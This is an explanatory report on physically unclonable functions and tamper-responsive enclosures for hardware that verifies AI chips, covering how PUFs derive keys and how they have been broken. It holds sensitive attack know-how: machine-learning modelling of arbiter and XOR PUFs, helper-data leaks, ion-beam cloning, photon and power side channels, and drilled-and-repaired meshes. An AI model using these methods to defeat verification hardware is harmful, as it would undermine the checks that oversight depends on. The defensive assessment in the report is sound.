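Lehn and colleagues use a Hamming code, one version of which protects four bits with three parity bits. A parity bit records whether the number of 1s in a chosen group is odd or even. Suppose four SRAM cells start up as 1011 at enrolment. The device calculates parity over bits 1, 2 and 4, then over bits 1, 3 and 4, then over bits 2, 3 and 4, and stores the results, 0, 1 and 0, as helper data. On a later start-up the cells read 1001, which gives parities of 0, 0 and 1. The last two differ from the helper data. Bit 3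 is the only bit that is in both of those groups but not in the first, so the device flips it and recovers 1011. After correcting all the blocks, the device hashes the result to produce the key.

If two bits in one block flip, this code corrects the wrong bit and turns two errors into three. An extra parity bit lets the device detect a double error and leave it alone. Lehn and colleagues found that, on short responses, some of the weaker codes made the worst cases worse than they were without correction.

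Helper data also reveals some information about the cells. Anyone who reads the parities 0, 1 and 0 can narrow the four cells from sixteen possibilities to two, 1011 or 0101. Codes that work on larger blocks give away less per cell. Imam and colleagues use a BCH code, a family that can correct many errors in one block, and calculate that its helper data reduces secrecy by 0.04 bits per stable cell on their SRAM chips and 0.09 on their microcontrollers. The designer has to subtract this loss before deciding how many cells to read, but in a survey of 37 PUF designs, Li and Merchant (2026), in *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI*, found only a handful of studies that measured how much secrecy was left after error correction.

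### A protocol tested on real chips

Imam and colleagues used these techniques to build a complete system that lets an SRAM PUF take a very large number of challenges despite its small memory.

In one memory-based design, the device records which cells are stable at enrolment and stores parity data for the whole memory. Enrolment takes place at the highest temperature in the test range, because more cells become unstable as the chip warms up. At every start-up, the device corrects the memory contents and hashes them into a temporary device key. When it receives a challenge, it reads the cells at one address, then hashes the device key, a number from the challenge and the local pattern of stable cells to find the next address. After seven readings, it hashes all the stable bits together into a 128-bit response.

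The number of readings needed depends on the measured quality of the memory. Each reading supplies 54 stable bits, and on the SRAM chips each of these contributes an estimated 0.343 bits of unpredictability after the loss to helper data. Seven readings give 7 × 54 × 0.343, or about 130 bits, just over the target of 128. With ideal cells, three readings would have been enough. All the unpredictability comes from the memory, and the hashing only spreads it over more challenges.

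To check a device, a server encrypts a session key with the response it expects and sends the encrypted key along with the challenge. Only a device that reproduces the response exactly can decrypt the key, and the response never crosses the network. The server uses each challenge-response pair once. A full exchange, including key set-up, takes about 12 milliseconds of processor time.

The team tested the PUF on 32 SRAM chips and 28 microcontroller boards. Repeated readings of the same device differed in 2.5 per cent of bits on the chips and 3.7 per cent on the boards. After error correction, the device key was correct in all 10,000 trials on the SRAM hardware and all 1,000 on the microcontroller. With no failures in 10,000 trials, the true failure rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000, which is good, but that limit is still far higher than the rates in the binomial example. The team also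 did not test the full range of temperatures and voltages.

Imam and colleagues assume that an attacker can listen to the network, alter or replay messages, and steal a device that is switched off, but cannot read the SRAM directly. They acknowledge that this last assumption is strong. It may not hold for their own microcontroller board, because other researchers have used voltage glitches to reopen that model's debug port. The server also stores responses unencrypted, so a break-in there would expose every unused challenge-response pair. For a safety device in a prover's building, preventing direct memory access is the harder condition to guarantee, since the prover would have months to work on the hardware.

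### Fingerprints for whole assemblies

A network tap is a circuit board with many components, and a PUF in one chip identifies only that chip. Someone could replace the network interface next to it without changing the PUF's response. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi warn that a device can contain authentic chips and still be compromised if an attacker has altered or substituted another part.

The German research project VE-FIDES combines fingerprints from several components into one for the whole system. A secure element, a small chip built to protect keys, collects them. Components with their own PUFs can supply a digital response. For simpler parts, the project looks for natural flaws to measure, such as the small errors of an analogue-to-digital converter or the offset of a magnetic sensor. The secure element records a reference fingerprint when the manufacturer assembles the device in a trusted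 environment. Once the device is in use, the secure element periodically repeats the measurements and compares them with the reference. It can also send the customer a signed report on request.

A legitimate repair changes the fingerprint, so the secure element needs a new reference afterwards, which it accepts only if the manufacturer signs the request. Anyone who obtained the manufacturer's signing key could therefore replace a component and have the secure element record the replacement as genuine. The scheme also focuses on critical and costly components, so an attacker might add a small part to an unused corner of the board without disturbing any of the fingerprints. Lippmann and colleagues describe an unfinished project that does not yet have a demonstrator, and they say that most existing methods for fingerprinting circuit boards work poorly when there is noise or the environment changes.

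Tashdid and colleagues propose a fingerprint for a package that contains several chips. Many advanced processors now consist of "chiplets", small chips from one or more suppliers, mounted side by side on a wiring layer called an interposer. Their design, InterPUF, relies on an interposer with reconfigurable wiring and compares how fast signals travel along pairs of routes through it, as in an arbiter PUF. A grid of 16 by 16 routing points would provide between 320 and 640 bits, enough for a 256-bit fingerprint after the controller discards the unstable ones. At enrolment, each chiplet combines its secret identity with the interposer's fingerprint and hashes the result. Later, the chiplet and the interposer jointly recompute that hash using a cryptographic method that hides each one's secrets from the other, and the check fails if the chiplet doesn't have the right identity.

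InterPUF can also check for altered wiring. The controller compares two matching routes and speeds up the slower one, a stage at a time, until its signal arrives first. The number of stages needed should be similar across an unaltered interposer. If someone has added a hidden circuit to a route, the extra delay should make that route stand out.

The results for InterPUF come from simulation. In a model of five chips, repeated readings agreed 98 per cent of the time and different chips differed in 46 per cent of bits, but these figures depend on how realistically the model simulates variation. Reconfigurable interposers are still mainly a research topic. The threat model also leaves out chiplets that their designers deliberately made malicious, which would have valid identities and pass the check.

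### Fingerprints from existing chips, by software alone

Adding a PUF circuit to a new safety device is fairly easy, but data centres already hold large numbers of AI chips that nobody can redesign. Li and Merchant review "software PUFs", which extract a fingerprint from ordinary hardware without changing its circuits.

The simplest method is to read SRAM at start-up. In several studies, different devices differ in roughly 43 to 51 per cent of bits, while repeated readings of one device differ in no more than about 10 per cent. But the operator normally has to restart the machine for every reading. Two alternatives use main memory (DRAM) and work while the machine is running. Software can stop refreshing part of the memory and see which cells lose their contents, which takes minutes. It can also read the memory faster than its specification allows and record the errors, which takes between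 3 and 90 milliseconds.

One design, G-PUF, works on graphics processors, the family that includes most AI chips. It runs the processor too fast while it multiplies matrices and uses the pattern of arithmetic errors as the response. Responses reportedly differed by 56 per cent between devices and by 10 per cent within a device. With a 256-bit response, that would mean about 25 errors from the genuine chip, well below the limit of 64. Li and Merchant found no demonstration of such a PUF on an ordinary commercial central processor. They also caution that the 37 studies used different test conditions, so the figures are only a rough guide.

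Software PUFs have a more basic weakness when the hardware's owner is the suspect, because the software that takes the reading also controls the result. Li and Merchant note that an attacker who controls the firmware or operating system may be able to record earlier responses and replay them, change the voltage or timing, or tamper with the enrolment data. Their survey covers protecting AI models on phones and similar devices from theft, where the model's owner may be able to rely on the low-level software, whereas in a data centre under inspection the prover controls that software. A software PUF could help an honest company keep track of its own chips, but a verifier would first need independent assurance about the firmware that takes the readings.

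### What a match leaves open

A match is strong evidence that the response came from the enrolled PUF, but much weaker evidence about the hardware around it. An SRAM PUF does not protect the rest of the chip from tampering, as O'Gara and colleagues note, because its memory cells start up in their usual pattern even if someone has altered the surrounding circuits or firmware. An attacker could also move the genuine chip to a different board, where it would still give correct responses. Petrie and Aarne suggest building a PUF into the enclosure so that the check covers the enclosure as well, an approach that a later section examines.

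A correct response does not prove that the device is where it appears to be. A counterfeit tap could forward each challenge over the network to the genuine tap in another building and return its response. Discarding used challenge-response pairs does not prevent this, because the genuine tap answers each new challenge. The operator needs to connect to the tap directly while it has no other connection, or time the replies closely enough to rule out a relay.

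Identification also depends on trusting the enroller. Tashdid and colleagues assume that enrolment takes place in a trusted environment. Paul and colleagues trust the chip's designer, the company that assembles the system and the party that checks it, but not the factory that makes the chip. A dishonest enroller can keep a copy of the database and use it to build an impostor, or knowingly enrol a compromised tap, which will pass every later check.

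An operator can reduce the first risk by attending the enrolment, choosing the challenges at random and keeping the only copy of the responses. But the manufacturer had access to the tap before the operator arrived, and could have used it to read the entire contents of an SRAM PUF or to collect enough responses from an arbiter PUF to predict the rest.

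## How have physically unclonable functions been broken?

An attacker can impersonate a PUF without copying its silicon by writing a program that predicts its responses, and the best-known strong PUFs are easy to predict. An SRAM PUF that only produces a secret key is immune to prediction, but researchers have copied one using laboratory equipment. Other attacks target the chip's enrolment records rather than the chip itself.

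### Predicting an arbiter PUF

An arbiter PUF with 64 stages accepts 2<sup>64</sup> challenges, but only 65 numbers determine all its responses. Each stage gives one of the two racing signals a small lead. If a later stage crosses the tracks, that lead moves to the other track. A stage's effect on the finish therefore depends on whether the number of crossings from that stage onwards is odd or even.

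To write this down, let *c<sub>i</sub>* be +1 if stage *i* sends the signals straight on and −1 if it crosses them, and let *x<sub>i</sub>* be the product of *c<sub>i</sub>* and every later *c*. For a PUF with *k* stages, the gap between the signals at the finish is

*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w<sub>k</sub>x<sub>k</sub>* + *w*<sub>*k*+1</sub>

where the *w*'s are fixed by the chip's own delays. The response is 1 if the total is positive and 0 if it is negative.

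For example, suppose a three-stage PUF has weights of 5, −3, 2 and 1 picoseconds. If the first stage is straight and the other two cross, the *x* values are +1, +1 and −1, the total is 5 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 1, and the response is 1. Switching the second stage to straight makes all three *x* values −1, so the total becomes −5 + 3 − 2 + 1 = −3 and the response is 0.

Anyone who knows the design can calculate the *x* values from the challenge, so they can learn from each observed pair whether one weighted sum is positive or negative. They can then use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find weights that fit the observations. Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues did this for simulated 64-stage PUFs in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (2010), using a desktop computer worth less than 1,000 euros. The table includes their results for XOR PUFs, which combine the outputs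 of several arbiter PUFs.

| Target | Pairs observed | Responses predicted correctly | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter PUF | 640 | 95% | 0.01 seconds |
| Arbiter PUF | 2,555 | 99% | 0.13 seconds |
| Arbiter PUF | 18,050 | 99.9% | 0.6 seconds |
| XOR of 4 arbiter PUFs | 12,000 | 99% | 4 minutes |
| XOR of 5 | 80,000 | 99% | 2 hours |
| XOR of 6 | 200,000 | 99% | 31 hours |

For a plain arbiter PUF with *k* stages, the number of challenge-response pairs needed is roughly 0.5 × (*k* + 1) divided by the error rate the attacker will accept. In the same experiments, doubling the stages to 128 roughly doubled the pairs needed for 99 per cent accuracy and roughly quadrupled the training time, but only to half a second. Ring-oscillator PUFs can be broken even more simply, by sorting the rings by speed, which gives the attacker the result of every comparison.

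Manufactured chips are no harder to model. In *Machine learning attacks on 65nm Arbiter PUFs*, 500 challenge-response pairs were enough to train a model that was 90 per cent accurate. If the network tap from the previous section builds its 256-bit response from 256 one-bit arbiter responses, an eavesdropper who recorded two checks would have 512 pairs. A 90 per cent accurate model would get about 26 of the 256 bits wrong, and the operator accepts up to 64 wrong bits. The model would therefore pass the check, even if the operator deletes used pairs to prevent replay.

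### Why XOR PUFs did not solve the problem

An XOR PUF sends the same challenge to several arbiter PUFs and outputs 1 if an odd number of them output 1. The result is no longer a simple weighted sum, and in the 2010 experiments the training time rose steeply with each added PUF. Designers hoped that a large enough XOR PUF would be infeasible to model, but they could not add PUFs indefinitely because an error caused by noise in any one of them flips the final output.

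In *The Gap Between Promise and Reality*, Becker (2015) used that noise to attack the design. If a response changes when the same challenge is repeated, at least one of the internal races was probably close. This gives information about the individual arbiter PUFs, so a learning algorithm can model them one at a time, and each additional PUF only adds some noise to the learning problem. In simulations with 128 stages, Becker needed 150,000 challenge-response pairs for an XOR of 4 arbiter PUFs, 300,000 for an XOR of 8 and 500,000 for an XOR of 16. With two million pairs, the model of an XOR of 32 was 84 per cent accurate, although that PUF was so unstable that it reproduced only 64 per cent of its responses.

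Becker also cloned a commercial radio tag sold for access control, payment and marking genuine goods. Each tag combined four responses from one arbiter PUF. Becker collected 1,024 response bits in less than 200 milliseconds by running the tag's normal protocol four times, and a laptop trained a model on them in about 40 seconds. The model predicted responses with 86 per cent accuracy, almost matching the tags' own consistency. A programmable card costing less than $25 and loaded with the model passed the check in the supplier's own verification software. The attack worked on all ten tags Becker tried.

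Designers responded to the reliability attack in two ways. One was to make the PUF more stable, and Wisiol, Graebnitz and colleagues proved that majority voting can stabilise an XOR PUF of any size. The other was to block repeated challenges at the interface. *Breaking XOR arbiter PUFs with chosen challenge attack* (2025) describes an attack that defeats both. The attacker sends closely related challenges instead of repeating one, and the responses also show how close the internal races are. The attack worked in simulation and on a programmable chip. The paper proposes an effective countermeasure, but it takes up a lot of chip area compared with the PUF.

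Ordinary prediction attacks have also improved. In *A fast deep learning method for security vulnerability study of XOR PUFs*, Mursi, Thapaliya and colleagues (2020) used a neural network to break an XOR of nine 64-stage arbiter PUFs in under ten minutes, which had previously taken more than a day and a half. *Neural Network Modeling Attacks on Arbiter-PUF-Based Designs* then cut the number of challenge-response pairs needed to attack several designs by a factor of ten.

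### Can anyone show that a strong PUF is safe?

New strong PUFs tend to look secure until someone builds an attack for them. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Interpose PUF, proposed in 2018 and broken by other researchers in 2020. Another design lasted from 2020 to 2024. Some of the broken designs had passed standard statistical tests of randomness, so passing these tests does not show that a PUF is secure. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) likewise warns that a huge number of challenges does not make the responses unpredictable.

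The underlying difficulty is the limited randomness in a small circuit. In *Modeling of Physical Unclonable Functions (PUF)*, a review of 222 papers, Ferens, Dushku and Kosta (2025) consider it unlikely that any strong PUF's responses could be entirely unrelated to one another. They found many designs with no known attack, but attribute this partly to researchers testing new designs with attacks built for old ones.

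Fei and colleagues propose to calculate how well any learning method could predict a PUF's responses from a given number of challenge-response pairs. This would be much better evidence of security than a list of failed attacks. But the calculation covers only what can be learned from the pairs, and an attacker who holds the device can measure other things.

An attacker's model can pass the check without predicting every bit correctly. According to Jin and van Dijk, attacks on some of the most advanced designs reach about 75 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Such a model would get about 64 of the tap's 256 bits wrong, so it would pass the operator's limit of 64 wrong bits roughly half the time. With a limit of 40, it would pass about once in 5,000 attempts, if its errors are independent.

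### Hiding the responses

A modelling attack learns from challenge-response pairs, so the obvious defence is to withhold them. The tap's operator might want one 256-bit check a week, which would expose 66,560 response bits in five years. Becker's equipment collected more than 5,000 bits a second from a tag that answered every query. The device must therefore limit queries itself, even when they come from the prover, who has the device in their building.

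Several protocols limit or disguise what an eavesdropper sees, with mixed results. Ferens and colleagues list these attacks:

- **Noise bifurcation** mixes in decoys, so that an eavesdropper cannot tell which response belongs to which challenge. An attack reached 92 per cent accuracy in five hours with 500,000 pairs.
- **Slender PUF** sends only part of each response. An attack reached about 93 per cent with 64,000 pairs.
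- **Lockdown** stops outsiders from querying the device freely. A simulated attack reached 98 per cent in 48 minutes, but it needed 4.8 million pairs, about 70 times what the tap would expose in five years.
- **Deception** hides both challenges and responses. The listed attack would take 228 years.

Lockdown and Deception have held up best on these figures, though a better learner could change that.

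A controlled PUF passes its responses through a one-way hash before anything leaves the chip. Rührmair and colleagues concluded that this stops modelling by anyone who can only use the chip's normal connections. InterPUF, the fingerprint for multi-chip packages, takes this approach. Tashdid and colleagues point out that attacks on it do poorly because attackers can't get the raw data through the interface, which doesn't show that the PUF itself is hard to model. Someone who gets a probe behind the hash only has to attack an ordinary strong PUF.

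A hashed response, like a key, has to be free of errors, so the device needs helper data, which gives the attacker another target.

### Attacks through helper data

If a device is enrolled more than once, its helper data can reveal more about its memory cells. In the earlier example, three parity bits left two possibilities for four memory cells. If the operator enrolled the device again with a different code and published the parity of all four cells, only one possibility would remain. Repeated enrolments of the same cells therefore need to use the same code, or a scheme designed for reuse.

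An attacker who can rewrite the helper data can learn more about the hidden cells by checking whether the device still recovers its key after each change. The result depends on the cells' contents, so each success or failure leaks a little about them. A designer can reduce this leak by hashing the helper data into the key along with the corrected response. Any change to the helper data then produces a wrong key, whatever the cells contain, so the attacker learns much less from a failure.

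A controlled PUF with a weak core is still vulnerable. Becker reports that error-correction data can reveal which responses are unstable, and his attack on XOR PUFs uses this information. Better error correction makes a device more dependable, but for a strong PUF it can also give an attacker training data.

### Reading and copying the chip

SRAM PUFs avoid the modelling problem because their cells are largely independent and the response stays inside the chip. Rührmair and colleagues caution that this does not make them safer overall, because an attacker can get the key by probing the cells' output before the chip processes it, which takes less probing than attacking a controlled PUF.

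In 2013, Helfmeier and colleagues made the first physical clone of a PUF. They edited a second chip with a focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and rewires circuits at microscopic scale, until its SRAM gave the same start-up response as the original. Chip companies use these machines to diagnose faults, and an attacker could rent time on one from a commercial laboratory. Ferens and colleagues list an ion-beam attack on an SRAM PUF that involved only 16 challenge-response pairs and took five minutes. Cloning a full key would involve many more cells and require considerable skill from the operator.

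Attackers can also break a PUF by measuring the light it emits. Transistors emit a few photons when they switch, and in 2014 Tajik and colleagues used these photons to measure the delays inside an arbiter PUF. They needed a sensitive optical bench and access to the back of the chip, but no challenge-response pairs. The method also worked on XOR arbiter PUFs, because the attacker could measure the delays in each component PUF separately.

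Other side channels require less equipment. *Efficient Power and Timing Side Channels* (2014) introduced the first attacks on XOR PUFs that use power consumption and timing, and *Combined Modeling and Side Channel Attacks* used side-channel measurements to model PUFs that had been too large to attack. Ferens and colleagues list an attack that predicted 94 per cent of a ring-oscillator PUF's responses from its electromagnetic emissions alone. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi describe changes to ring-oscillator PUFs that reduce such emissions with a moderate increase in area.

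Even if a PUF is sound, an attacker may be able to get its key by attacking the system that uses it. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) recovers the PUF key from a scheme that used the key to protect a neural network's weights. An operator should therefore have the whole key-handling design examined, including the parts outside the PUF.

Researchers have studied physical attacks on PUFs much less than attacks that predict a PUF's responses. In Ferens and colleagues' review, about 3 per cent of the attempts to model or copy a PUF were invasive, so the lack of published attacks on a particular SRAM design is weak evidence that it is safe.

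### Stolen records and dishonest suppliers

If a thief steals the enrolment database of an arbiter PUF, enrolling the device again with new challenges doesn't restore security, because the thief can train a model on the stolen records and predict the new responses. Five years of weekly checks would need 66,560 stored response bits, more than three times as many as Rührmair and colleagues used to predict responses with 99.9 per cent accuracy.

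The manufacturer of the radio tags in Becker's study stored an encrypted model of each tag's PUF on the tag itself, so that a reader could check the tag without a database. Every offline reader needed the decryption key, and anyone with that key could clone any tag they could read.

An operator can keep the database of challenge-response pairs offline and release a few at a time, but it is safer to store nothing that lets a thief impersonate the device. The SRAM PUF can generate a private key that never leaves the chip, while the operator records only the matching public key. A thief can't use the public key to impersonate the device, although someone who can alter the records could still substitute a different key.

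Database precautions don't help if the supplier chose the PUF's response. Electrical stress ages transistors, and Ferens and colleagues describe research showing that deliberate ageing could give an SRAM PUF a chosen pattern. A malicious supplier could then ship a device whose "random" key it already knows. The researchers also designed a circuit to prevent this, but the operator would have to rely on the same supplier to include it. As a cheaper precaution, the operator could mix their own secret random number into the key at enrolment. The supplier would then also have to extract that number from the device.

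### When the genuine device fails

A PUF's responses can also change without an attack. In measurements that Rührmair and colleagues cite, a temperature change of 45 °C altered 4.6 per cent of an arbiter PUF's responses, and a 2 per cent change in supply voltage altered 2.2 per cent. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi cite work in which most SRAM cells kept their start-up state across a wide temperature range.

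Drift makes it harder to choose the acceptance limit. Suppose ageing doubles the tap's error rate from 6 to 12 per cent. A limit of 64 wrong bits would still almost never reject the tap, but a limit of 40 would reject it about 3 per cent of the time. Only the lower limit keeps out a 75 per cent accurate model, so an operator who loosens it to accommodate old hardware also makes it easier for an impostor to pass.

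Re-enrolment deals with drift by recording a new baseline. It has to happen while the device still passes the old check, with someone present to make sure nobody swaps it. If the operator waits until a tap fails the check and then enrols whatever is in the rack, an attacker only has to install a counterfeit and wait for it to fail.

### Which uses are still defensible?

The table compares these results with Ansari's three tiers of attacker, assuming that the attacker physically possesses the device, as a prover would.

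| Use of the PUF | Commercial actor | Well-resourced group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter or XOR responses sent openly | Not defensible | Not defensible | Not defensible |
| Strong PUF with hashed responses and a strict query limit | Defensible if few responses ever leave the chip | Doubtful, because of side channels and helper data | Not defensible |
| SRAM PUF producing a key that stays on the chip | Defensible if firmware blocks access to the memory | Defensible only with protection against side channels and voltage glitches | Not defensible alone |

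For a new safety device, an SRAM PUF is a better choice than a strong PUF at every tier. The main advantage of a strong PUF is that it avoids the cost of ordinary cryptography, which matters for a radio tag worth a few cents but hardly at all for a network tap in a data centre.

An SRAM PUF still makes each copy harder to make, even for a state. A state that wants to clone a tap's key has to get at the chip, and probably open its package. If the state fears discovery, the operator's best chance of catching it is to ensure that reaching the chip leaves a trace or destroys the key.

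## How can an enclosure detect that it has been opened?

A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors that detect a break-in and a circuit that responds by erasing the device's keys or disabling its chip. It works without an inspector, so it can also protect a device from an attacker who doesn't mind getting caught. Such enclosures are used in payment terminals and in hardware security modules (HSMs), the small computers that banks and cloud companies use to store their cryptographic keys.

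### Meshes, sensors and batteries

The simplest sensor is a switch under the lid, but it doesn't detect someone drilling through the side. Better enclosures wrap the electronics in a mesh, a flexible sheet with fine conductive tracks running back and forth across it. A circuit inside continually measures the tracks' resistance or capacitance (how much charge they hold at a given voltage). Drilling through a track changes the reading and sets off an alarm.

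The spacing of the tracks determines the smallest hole that the mesh is certain to detect. Suppose the tracks and the gaps between them are each 0.1 mm wide. A drill that clips the edge of a track may leave the rest of it conducting, so a hole is certain to cut through a track only if it is at least 0.3 mm wide, the width of two tracks and a gap. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) reports that the tracks around IBM's 4765 module were at most 0.3 mm apart, on four layers whose layout varied between units. HP's Atalla module had a single loop, with tracks and gaps 1 mm wide.

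Other sensors can detect attacks that leave the mesh intact. Petrie and Aarne list detectors for radiation, lasers, voltage glitches, temperature and sudden changes in temperature. Temperature matters partly because a frozen memory chip can hold its data for a while without power. They also suggest letting several sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot block the response by disabling one part.

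All of this needs power, even when the device is in a box or on a shelf. A conventional HSM therefore has a battery that powers the sensors and the memory holding the keys. If the battery runs out, the keys are lost and nobody can vouch for the device any longer. HP's module used ten batteries. IBM specified its module for use between 10 and 35 °C. Manufacturers typically send such devices by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs, because heat or vibration in transit could set off a false alarm.

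The battery also limits how thoroughly the circuit can measure. If a low-power circuit checks only a track's resistance, an attacker can defeat it while the device is completely off by measuring the track and replacing it with a matching resistor.

### What the FIPS 140 levels certify

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware and software. It has four levels, which require roughly the following physical protection:

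| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality components |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, such as seals or an opaque coating |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and erasure of keys if someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction, and protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages |

Products certified at levels 3 and 4 can differ greatly. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) describes Amazon's key-management HSM, certified at level 3, as a hard metal case with a removable cover and a tamper switch. IBM's 4767, certified at level 4, has a mesh and sensors for voltage and temperature. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale, all from IBM or Private Machines.

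An operator cannot tell from the certification level how small a hole the enclosure can detect. HP's module held certificates at both level 3 and level 4, and the only difference Immler and colleagues could find was that the level 4 version also erased its keys outside a set temperature range. HP's mesh was still much coarser than IBM's. An operator choosing an enclosure for a network tap should therefore ask for the track spacing and the areas the mesh leaves uncovered, as well as the certificate.

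### Erasing keys or destroying the chip

Erasing the keys is enough for a safety device that only produces evidence, such as a network tap, because without its signing key it can't produce evidence that the verifier would accept. But an attacker who breaks into a licensing module, which is meant to stop an AI chip from running, may still have a working chip after the keys are erased. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the enclosure to disable the chip permanently before the attacker can reach the controls.

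Researchers have described three ways to disable a chip when its enclosure detects that it has been opened. A capacitor can send a damaging voltage through the chip, which requires only simple additions to an existing board. Antifuses, tiny connections that close permanently under a high voltage, can scramble settings the chip needs to work, but the manufacturer has to design them into the chip. Nanothermite, a reactive powder on the chip's surface, can burn through the circuits when a small current ignites it, and is the most experimental of the three.

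The BSides Las Vegas talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) proposes a cruder method in which a commercial detonator, costing about $9, is built into the chip's heat sink. In six tests on Nvidia P100 processors, detonators pulverised two chips, knocked one loose from its board, and had little or no clear effect in the other three tests. The speaker nonetheless calls the method reliable and ready for immediate use. Users would also need permits to store, ship and install explosives, and technicians would have to work beside them.

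### A cover that generates the key

An enclosure does not need a battery if its cover is a PUF. The device derives its key from tiny irregularities in the cover each time it starts. Drilling through the cover changes these irregularities, so the device can no longer derive the same key.

*B-TREPID* (2018) introduced an envelope of this kind that needed a custom manufacturing process. Immler and colleagues then made a version from ordinary flexible circuit board. Their cover is 140 mm square and about a quarter of a millimetre thick. Sixteen transmitting electrodes cross sixteen receiving electrodes in 256 places, and each crossing acts as a capacitor of about 50 picofarads. Slight roughness in the copper makes each capacitance a little different. Grounded copper layers above and below shield the electrodes from outside interference.

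The differences are about a thousand times smaller than the capacitances, so the circuit measures the differences directly by driving two neighbouring transmitting electrodes with opposite signals. If one crossing has a capacitance of 50.00 picofarads and the other 50.03, the common part cancels and the receiver picks up only the difference of 0.03 picofarads, or 30 femtofarads. The 256 crossings give 128 such differences.

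The device turns each difference into a symbol by sorting it into bins. With bins 6.6 femtofarads wide, a difference of 30 falls into the fifth bin above zero, whose centre is 29.7. At enrolment, the device stores the offset of 0.3 as helper data. If a later reading is 31, the device subtracts 0.3 and gets 30.7, still in the fifth bin. If drilling has changed the reading to 38, the corrected value of 37.7 falls into the sixth bin and the symbol is wrong. Error correction can repair a few wrong symbols, but too many produce a useless key.

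A start-up then runs as follows:

1. The circuit checks every electrode for breaks and short circuits.
2. It measures the 128 differences, averaging ten readings of each, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
3. It derives the key and uses it to decrypt the device's firmware and secrets.
4. While the device runs, the circuit keeps measuring the cover. If a value moves too far or too fast, the device erases the decrypted data.

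Immler and colleagues measured 115 covers. With bins 3.4 femtofarads wide, an average of at most 0.1 per cent of symbols were wrong at room temperature. If errors are independent, about one start-up in eight would produce at least one wrong symbol, so the design needs error correction even in good conditions. The team also tested the covers from −20 to +60 °C. To allow for changes in the environment, they roughly doubled the bin width, which reduced the information in each symbol from 5.2 bits to 4.2. Wider bins also make slight damage harder to detect.

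The team then drilled into the covers. The table shows how many of the 128 symbols each attack changed and how much of the key's unpredictability it destroyed.

| Attack | Symbols changed | Unpredictability destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole, no repair | At least 23 | 80 bits |
| 5 mm hole, cut tracks rejoined with copper wire | 18 | 62 bits |
| 0.3 mm hole, cut tracks rejoined | 8 | 28 bits |

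An attacker who drills a hole and manages to read all the undamaged parts of the cover still has to guess the rest. Guessing 80 bits is impractical, but 28 bits have only about 270 million possible values, which a computer can search quickly. A small hole with a skilful repair is therefore the most serious of the three attacks. A separate check on the total capacitance of each crossing would have detected even this attack, but that check is an ordinary alarm, which protects the key only if the attacker cannot bypass the circuit that runs it.

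Some test conditions favoured the attacker. For the 5 mm hole, the team left out the heat sink, opened the target chip in advance and rejoined half of the cut electrodes from the inside before fitting the cover. A 0.3 mm drill would also be too short to reach the circuit board, which is 7.4 mm below the cover. However, the team tested only the top cover, did not study the seam between the covers and lacked the tools for a more advanced repair. X-rays showed the mesh clearly but did not reveal the capacitances.

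In a talk at a hacker camp (CCC, 2019), a researcher working on these enclosures said their main drawbacks were sensitivity to the environment and ageing. An ageing cover would need to be re-enrolled, with the same precautions as an ageing chip.

An enclosure PUF is also better at protecting secrets than at disabling a chip. To stop an AI chip from running, the key would have to unlock something the chip cannot work without, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that one dishonest employee at the manufacturer could leak that firmware, and an attacker could then use it on every chip.

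### Detecting intruders by radio

Wrapping a whole server in a mesh is difficult and expensive. Staat and colleagues instead put two antennas inside a metal case. A signal from one antenna bounces off the walls, boards and cables before it reaches the other, so inserting a needle or moving a cable changes the signal received. The system measures the signal's strength at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz and compares the result with a reference recorded when the case was known to be intact.

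To test this, the team drilled a grid of holes in the lid and had a robot lower metal needles through them, so they could repeat each attack exactly. In an empty box, the system detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm inside. The harder test used a working Dell server and needles 1 mm thick, inserted 40 mm deep. For ten days the team alternated the processors between idle and full load to vary the temperature. Before the attacks began, they took 300 readings and discarded the 30 per cent of frequencies that fluctuated most.

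With the alarm threshold set just high enough to avoid false alarms, a laboratory instrument detected needles at 114 to 116 of the 117 holes. Radio chips costing less than $5 detected them at 90 to 108. However, the needle could have reached 53 other holes, and the team excluded nearly all of them because the antennas covered that part of the case poorly. The system is also less sensitive near the walls, and a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire might be harder to detect. The measuring equipment was outside the case, where a real attacker could have interfered with it.

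Radio sensing still needs a battery, because the system must treat any loss of power as a possible break-in. Its main advantage over a mesh is that a technician can open the case for a repair, close it and record a new reference.

Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, examined how much a cooling fan disturbs the radio signal. They inserted a 0.3 mm needle 20 mm into a desktop computer at 250 positions. With the fan off and a 7 GHz bandwidth, they detected every insertion. But a band that wide may break radio regulations, so they also tried a bandwidth of 20 MHz. They then added a board with 64 small reflectors, which software can switch between two states to change how the signal bounces around the case.

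| Narrow band, 20 megahertz | Intact readings that raise an alarm | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Fan on, same threshold | 83% | 7% |
| Fan on, higher threshold | 0% | 77% |
| Fan on, higher threshold, reflectors tuned to cancel the fan's effect | 0% | 23% |

The reflectors recovered what the fan had cost, but the system still missed almost a quarter of the needles.

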